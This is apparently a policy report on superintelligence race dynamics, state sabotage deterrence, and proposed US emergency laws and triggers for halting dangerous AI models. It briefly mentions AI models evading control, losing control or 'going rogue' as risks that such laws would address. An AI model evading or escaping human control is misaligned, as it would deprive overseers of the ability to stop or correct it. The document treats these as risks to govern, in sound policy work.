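*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants the two main assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and argues that they are reasons not to race. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. If both hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their nuclear deterrents and might attack it before it was complete.

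Katzke and Futerman describe three ways a project could avoid provoking an attack by rivals. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its need for electricity, chips and well-known researchers. Or rivals might expect to win themselves, in which case the race would be so close that it would leave no time for safety. Security also poses a dilemma, because a rival that can steal the model's weights keeps pace, while one that cannot has more reason to attack.

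They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one side races, their argument requires the racer to get 2 and the other side 0. (Their printed table swaps these two values, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.) If a government believes its rival will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%.

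These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the value of winning. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 2, a government would need to be more than 33% confident that its rival would hold back before it did the same. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is better whatever the rival does. Aschenbrenner thinks an American victory could make the world safe, so he would assign winning a high value. Katzke and Futerman assign it a low value because the winner might lose control of its own AI system or lose its democracy.

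Another of their examples shows what an agreement would have to achieve. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. To change their minds, inspections would have to lower their estimate for China from 20% to below 10%.

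*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before resorting to war. They would start with spying, then covertly corrupt training data or damage chips. If that failed, they could openly attack cooling systems and power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. The writers call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction and expect it to deter any state from making such a bid. Burying the data centres would not prevent sabotage, because construction would take three to five times as long and give rivals years to interfere.

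This deterrent may be less stable than they suggest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to be good enough to stop terrorists from stealing the models but poor enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. The security that supporters of a national project want would upset that balance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

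*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. That would be especially self-defeating for the United States, because its project would depend on chips made in Taiwan.

These objections apply more to a declared race for dominance than to state control itself. Private developers close to superintelligence would alarm China too, but an official programme aimed at dominance would remove any doubt about what the United States intended. A programme to protect model weights from theft could truthfully be presented as defensive. An allied project that invited China to invest might alarm it even less, though China would notice that the United States kept a majority of the votes.

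### Who would control the project

Supporters and critics of a merger both fear that a few people could use superintelligence to seize power. Aschenbrenner thinks a company's chief executive is a greater danger than the government. He argues that courts, elections and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government, while the special governance of AI companies failed its first test. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's main officials.

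Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. When there are several developers, each can detect misconduct at the others and has a commercial reason to sell its best models widely. Under a single project, a president or project leader could keep the best system for private use. Katzke and Futerman doubt that checks on power written for human officials would constrain whoever controlled a superintelligence.

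Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project is strong if the alternative is one unregulated company, but weaker if it is several regulated ones. His comparison with nuclear weapons also assumes that existing institutions would still work even when the project could replace many of the people who can now limit a leader by refusing to cooperate.

A central project could be designed to reduce the danger. Forethought suggests limiting it to initial training and safety tests, and requiring it to share models slightly behind its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. A rule could also require it to sell the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Such rules need outside enforcement, and a project with a large enough lead might ignore them.

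Aschenbrenner thinks some version of the project is inevitable. Forethought disagrees, because the government can work closely with developers through defence contracts, and because rising costs tend to reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. Events so far fit Forethought's view better, although Aschenbrenner's predicted date of 2027 or 2028 has not arrived.

### What could happen within six months

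Security conditions are the only option that a government could largely carry out in that time. A workable order would be:

1. In the first week, the president puts one official in charge and asks every frontier developer for its security plans and latest test results.
2. By the end of the first month, agencies add security terms to the contracts they already have, and intelligence officers brief company staff who hold clearances.
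3. In the second and third months, developers move their best weights to fewer sites, cut the number of people who can copy them and limit how fast data can leave the building.
4. From the fourth month, government teams try to steal the weights, and the developers repair whatever let them in.

Security clearances would delay a nationalized or joint project. A new top-secret clearance has often taken more than six months in recent years, and foreign citizens, who make up much of the research staff, normally cannot get one. Officials would have to identify and vet key people well before a crisis. If a developer refused the government's terms, the government would also need a legal power to impose them.

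A merger of AI companies could exist on paper within six months. Officials would first have to protect the companies' talks from antitrust suits. Boards would then have to agree on a price and a structure, and Congress would have to agree on the money. After that, engineers would have to work with software written for different hardware, since Google trains on its own chips and others rely on Nvidia's or Amazon's. It would be faster to choose one developer to lead and have the others lend it chips and staff. That would require deciding beforehand which company would lead, on terms the other companies would accept, and planning how to keep researchers who had not agreed to work for the government or a former competitor.

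Intelsat is a discouraging precedent for setting up an allied project quickly. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how Congress passed the American law in 1962, governments signed interim agreements in 1964, and the permanent agreements took effect only in 1973. More recently, the United States, Britain and Australia needed 18 months after announcing their AUKUS pact to settle how Australia would get nuclear-powered submarines. In six months, leaders could probably sign a short interim agreement to share test results and coordinate chip exports. A ban on large training runs would need domestic law in most member countries, and the shared data centres would take longer still.

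A single world body could not be set up on this timescale. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and its statute did not come into force until July 1957. That agency only inspects and assists, while MAGIC would have to take over the work of the most valuable companies in the world. The United States and China might manage a temporary mutual halt in six months if inspectors already had a tested way to check large data centres. Such a method can be developed before either country has decided on a joint project.

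## Drafting AI emergency laws and decision procedures in advance

To halt a dangerous training run today, an American president would have to stretch a law written for steel shortages or foreign sanctions. Some members of Congress want a law written specifically for dangerous AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated a fourth. The proposals differ mainly in who must be convinced of the danger before anything is stopped.

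### The four texts

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that they turned a discussion draft into a bill in seven weeks, which it calls fast for Congress. Politico published Anthropic's bill on 16 October. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November, and Obernolte has not formally backed the new version. At the start of December, Senator Adam Schiff put forward the MONITOR Act, and three House members released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

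| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A developer wants to release an advanced model | A model falls short of federal standards, or poses a serious and immediate danger | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | New Commerce Department regulator | Commerce secretary | A court |
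| Who has to make the case | The government | The developer | The developer before deployment, the government in an emergency | The government, before it can act |
| What the government can do | Suspend or limit development, release or internal use | Refuse permission to release | Block a release, halt a model, limit how fast capabilities grow | Block a model |
| Timing | About 45 days, then up to 90 at a time | No release until approval | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | After a court ruling |

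The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A model that could automate AI research would not obviously qualify. Officials would have to argue that it was likely to escape control, or wait for a more dangerous successor. British ministers would have much the same difficulty under the Civil Contingencies Act.

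The bill also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the regulator could raise that figure but not lower it. Kaplan wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. Unless the revision fixes this, the emergency power could not cover some of the models it is meant for.

In other ways the July text is strong. It covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act probably does not. Developers would have 72 hours to report incidents such as stolen weights or loss of control, and 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, a thousand times the maximum fine under the Defense Production Act. A wilful violation could mean ten years in prison. According to PolicyRisk, which summarizes legislation,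 provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days, final orders could last up to 90 days and be renewed, and courts would have to handle disputes quickly.

Section 8 would make these orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order issued on that ground. The Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would be almost useless for a safety halt, because a president who relied on them would be acting against the will of Congress, where presidential power is weakest under Justice Jackson's test. Officials could still use the older laws for other purposes, such as getting chips for testing. The president would gain one clear power and lose several legally doubtful ones, which would be an improvement only if the definitions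 cover the right models.

The MONITOR Act avoids the need to prove an emergency, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. But this requirement would do little about a company that kept its best model for its own research. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff also argues for independent monitors inside AI companies. Monitors could at least notice such a model.

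Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a minimum level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs describes the bill's emergency authority as "targeted" and its rules as a minimum that states can add to.

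The proposal's weakness is that most of its measures would begin 18 months after enactment. At the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. The emergency halting power would start almost immediately, so for the first year and a half the secretary could stop a model but would lack most of the tests needed to decide which models to stop.

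Under Anthropic's bill, according to The Next Web, officials could block a model only by first showing a judge that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That is probably right about timing. Today a president can sign an order and leave the developer to challenge it, whereas under this bill the developer could carry on while the judge considered the evidence. However, an order that a court has already approved is less likely to be struck down soon afterwards. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws, but that would not remove the delay.

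None of the four is law. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the House floor. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced under the incoming Democratic majority.

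### Choosing a trigger

| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability measurement | A model passes a published score on AI research tasks | Officials cannot easily invent or ignore it | Tests are least precise for the best models |
| Incident | Thieves copy a model's weights | Hard to deny | It may come too late, or never |
| Executive finding | A secretary declares a model dangerous | Takes hours | The official may be wrong, dishonest or unwilling |
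| Court finding | A judge accepts the government's evidence | Hard to abuse | The developer continues in the meantime |

Even a trigger based on measurement, which seems the most objective kind, depends on someone's choice of test, and developers can then aim to stay just below the threshold. Fixed thresholds also go out of date, as the 10^26-operation one has. It would be better for a statute to name the body that sets the threshold and require it to update the threshold every few months.

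Incidents are easier to agree on as triggers. The breaches of summer 2026 prompted a House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models the department considers too dangerous, and would require companies to build the technical means to do so (Politico, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology law, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, October 2026). But a company could automate its research without any model going rogue, and an incident trigger would then never be activated.

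The Kill Switch Act's actual trigger is an executive finding, so the law has no effect if the president does not believe in the danger. The events of 2026 suggest that this risk is at least as serious as the more common worry that a president will make such findings too freely. Lau and colleagues report that President Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September, less than a month before he signed the White House Accord.

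American surveillance law combines an executive decision with court review. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize foreign-intelligence wiretapping immediately but must apply to a special court for approval within seven days. Under a similar AI law, an official could order a short halt, and a judge would decide whether it continues. Certain measurements or incidents could automatically trigger an investigation.

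### How often an alarm would be wrong

Any trigger will sometimes raise a false alarm, and false alarms are common when the event it detects is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance of reaching the threshold of transformative AI in a given quarter. A test raises an alarm in 90% of the quarters when the threshold is reached, but also in 10% of the quarters when it is not.

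In 1,000 such quarters, the threshold would arrive in 50 and the test would catch 45 of them. It would also raise an alarm in 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 alarms would be right, or 32%:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

On these numbers, about two in three alarms from a test that sounds 90% reliable would be false. Officials would get an average of about two false alarms before the real one, and by then they might have stopped taking the alarms seriously.

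A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's errors.

| Chance that the threshold arrives this quarter | Chance after one alarm | Chance after two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% |

If the second test were negative, the middle row would return to its original 5%. But two tests built from similar coding tasks would tend to be wrong in the same cases, so the second should use different evidence, such as how much of a company's research its AI systems did last month. Requiring two alarms would also increase the share of real cases missed from 10% to 19%.

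If there is a 32% chance that an alarm is real, a step is worth taking when the harm it would prevent in a real case is more than about twice the harm it would do in a false alarm. Demanding a company's test results easily meets this standard, and so does pausing a training run for ten days, since engineers can resume it. OpenAI voluntarily paused training of its most capable models in September, so a pause is at least technically possible.

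Even if the danger is human extinction, the government should weigh seizing the company immediately against imposing a ten-day pause, running the second test and seizing the company if the test confirms the danger, rather than against doing nothing. The government loses very little by waiting, as long as the pause holds. A takeover on a false alarm could drive away the staff, and the government might never give the company back.

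The argument for starting with reversible steps fails if the harm can happen during the pause. If somebody is copying a model's weights out of the building, a ten-day review is too slow, and officials should cut the connection before they review anything. Repeated pauses also do harm that officials may not see, such as driving customers to a foreign supplier.

These figures understate the uncertainty. Nobody can measure how often a test would detect the threshold, because it hasn't been reached yet. The 5% is also a guess, and METR's evidence of faster progress inside Anthropic is a reason to raise it.

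### Evidence on abuse

Emergency powers can do harm even when the emergency is real, because leaders may use them for other purposes. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. This increase is relative, and most democracies still did not decline. If four in every hundred would otherwise have declined over some period, a 75% increase would make it seven.

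Causation is harder to establish. A war or an uprising can damage a democracy and also cause its leader to declare an emergency, and a leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare one as a first step. Statistical controls can remove only part of this confounding. The study is good evidence that emergencies and democratic decline go together, but weaker evidence that the emergency powers caused the decline.

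Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt partly avoid the problem in *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022) by studying natural disasters, whose timing leaders don't control. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt compared countries by how much power those provisions give the executive. In disasters of the same severity, more people died where the provisions gave the executive more power. Human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. Their preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. However, countries with strong emergency provisions may also have weaker public services, which would raise the death toll regardless of the constitution.

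Both studies concern general emergencies, in which a government may be able to censor the press or detain people. A power to pause a few companies' training runs is far narrower, so the 75% figure probably does not apply to it. But officials who take control of a frontier model might use it to hold on to power, a danger that neither study measured. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which one federal judge found to be retaliation for public criticism, also shows that an administration may use a security power against a company it dislikes. The safest design would let officials stop a model but not use it themselves.

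### Making renewal harder each time

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed limits on emergency powers in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a large terrorist attack, the president could act alone only until Congress had time to meet. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. At that last stage, 88 members of the House or 21 senators could end an emergency by refusing to renew it, so a president would need support well beyond his own party to continue one for long.

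An ordinary sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless a majority renews it. Frightened majorities often renew such powers, as Congress did with most of the expiring parts of the PATRIOT Act. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each successive renewal would make this less likely.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think schemes like this will fail when they matter. In their view, legislators who believe an attack is coming will find a way around a voting rule, and if they don't, a minority may end powers the country still needs. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that public opinion and elections restrain presidents much more than statutes do. The record of the National Emergencies Act supports them, since emergencies declared under it have lasted for decades. But Ackerman's rule would be much harder to ignore, because it would end an emergency if Congress did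 nothing, whereas the Act requires Congress to act to end one.

South Africa's constitution comes close to the scheme. A state of emergency there initially lasts up to 21 days. A majority of the National Assembly can extend it by up to three months, and later extensions need a 60% vote. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers used a disaster law instead of declaring an emergency. That law let them extend their powers a month at a time without a vote, and they did so for about two years. Strict rules on one power can lead a government to use another with looser rules, which is the best argument for an exclusivity clause like the one in the July FRONTIER text.

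Ackerman's timetable also suits AI poorly. After a terrorist attack, the danger tends to fall with each quiet month, so it makes sense to require a larger majority for each renewal. With AI, the danger could rise every month as developers abroad catch up. A nine-month window would need 80% support by the seventh month, perhaps just when the halt was most useful. A single increase to 60% would suit AI better, with new test results published before each vote.

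### An outline of a standby law

The following outline is an illustration that no legislator has proposed. It borrows from the American bills, surveillance law and Ackerman. It focuses on powers useful in many kinds of AI crisis, because the parts of past emergency drafts that lasted best were not tied to a particular scenario.

1. **Inquiry.** An inquiry opens automatically if a developer reports stolen weights or loss of control, or if a model passes a published score on AI research tasks. The developer has 48 hours to give government testers its results, training plans and access to the model.
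2. **Hold.** The Commerce secretary can pause a named training run or the internal use of a named model for up to ten days. The secretary must cite two different kinds of evidence in writing, and the director of national intelligence must also sign. The same order can cover any rival's model that passes the same score.
3. **Court.** The hold lapses unless three judges confirm it within the ten days. They hear secret evidence in private, with a technical adviser of their own, and can extend the hold by up to 45 days.
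4. **Congress.** Both houses can extend it by 30 days with a simple majority. Any later extension needs 60%.
5. **Limits.** Officials may use a paused model only to test it. They cannot restrict publication, order employees to stay or act against a company because of what it has said in public.
6. **Payment.** The government compensates the developer if the inquiry finds no serious danger.
7. **Expiry.** For safety halts, this law replaces all other federal powers. It ends after three years unless Congress renews it.

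The payment clause is the most debatable. Courts would probably not require the government to compensate developers for a short halt, and doing so could cost billions, though a cap would limit the cost. But compensation would give officials a reason to check the evidence and developers less reason to hide an alarming result.

The two-signature requirement protects against a rash secretary but not against an administration that refuses to act. Congress could let the judges order a hold at the request of an independent scientific panel, but a president would probably object that the decision belongs to the executive. The automatic inquiry would partly address the problem of inaction by producing evidence that members of Congress could demand.

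### A 90-day calendar

The calendar applies the outline to a warning that arrives on day 0.

| Days | Decision | Can be settled beforehand | Depends on facts at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Open the inquiry | Duty officers, contacts at each developer, the wording of the demand | What happened, and to which model |
| 3–5 | Run a second test, then impose a hold or stand down | Cleared testers, a standing contract for computing power, a draft order | Whether the tests agree, and whether anyone has copied the weights |
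| 6–15 | Court confirms the hold or lets it lapse | A panel of judges, cleared lawyers on both sides, an adviser | How good the evidence is, and what the developer says |
| 16–45 | Narrow the hold, widen it to rivals, or negotiate abroad | A draft antitrust request, a private channel to China, a rehearsed inspection method | How close the rivals are, and whether other states will pause |
| 46–60 | Congress votes | Short bill text, secure briefings for members | Whether members are convinced |
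| 61–90 | End the hold or write lasting rules | Several drafts of those rules | What the testers have learned about the model |

Waiting until day 5 for the second test does little harm, because the length of tasks AI can complete grows about 3% in five days at METR's November pace.

Some of the preparation costs little. The July FRONTIER text would require each large developer to register three points of contact, and a lawyer could draft the hold order in a week. Testers cost more, because they need security clearances and AI companies pay far more than the government does. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's plan for federal testing, warned that a release requirement binds only as far as the testing agency has the staff and tools to enforce it. It added that because there are roughly five frontier developers, the government might test models faster and more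 independently than a new industry of private assessors. A standing team of testers would be useful even if Congress never passed a standby law.

The calendar is most likely to break down between days 16 and 45. If a foreign developer is close behind and its government refuses to pause, the hold will start to reduce the United States' lead, and drafters cannot know in advance by how much. Officials could agree beforehand on conditions for lifting the hold, such as evidence that a rival had matched the paused model, but they might not keep to them.

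### Plans that only reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls organizations' plans for disasters they cannot control "fantasy documents". He argues that their real use is to persuade the public, and sometimes the planners, that experts can manage the danger.

One of his cases is the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Alyeska, the oil company consortium responsible for first response to spills in Alaska's Prince William Sound, had promised in its plan to get equipment to a spill within five hours. When the tanker ran aground in March 1989, the equipment took more than twelve, because the response barge was awaiting repairs and crews first had to load it. The plan had helped reassure people that tankers could use the sound safely.

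A 90-day calendar could easily become such a document. It assumes testers can evaluate an unfamiliar model in three days and developers will report honestly. Players in RAND's exercises wanted to shut machines down but doubted that the government could do it, and a draft order would not have changed that. Legislators who have a plan might also conclude that it is safe to let developers go faster, much as companies can already cite the audits promised in the White House Accord, though no auditor has finished one yet.

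Clarke's objection applies more strongly to promises of control than to preparation in general. A signed contract, a tester with a security clearance and a working phone number are useful even if the rest of the plan fails. The parts that promise control should be rehearsed. Once a year, a developer could pause a real training run for an hour while officials timed how long it took to stop, and testers could have three days to assess a model they had never seen. If a rehearsal fails, the result and timings should go to Congress, since the agency that wrote the plan has an incentive to call the exercise a success.

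A standby law could make such rehearsals matter by barring a developer from starting a larger training run until it had shown that it could stop the current one. Evacuation planning had a similar consequence in another of Clarke's cases, the Long Island Lighting Company's new nuclear plant at Shoreham. In the 1980s the company needed an evacuation plan for the plant. Suffolk County had concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part, so the company wrote a plan that relied on its own employees to direct traffic. State and county officials rejected it, and the plant never ran commercially.
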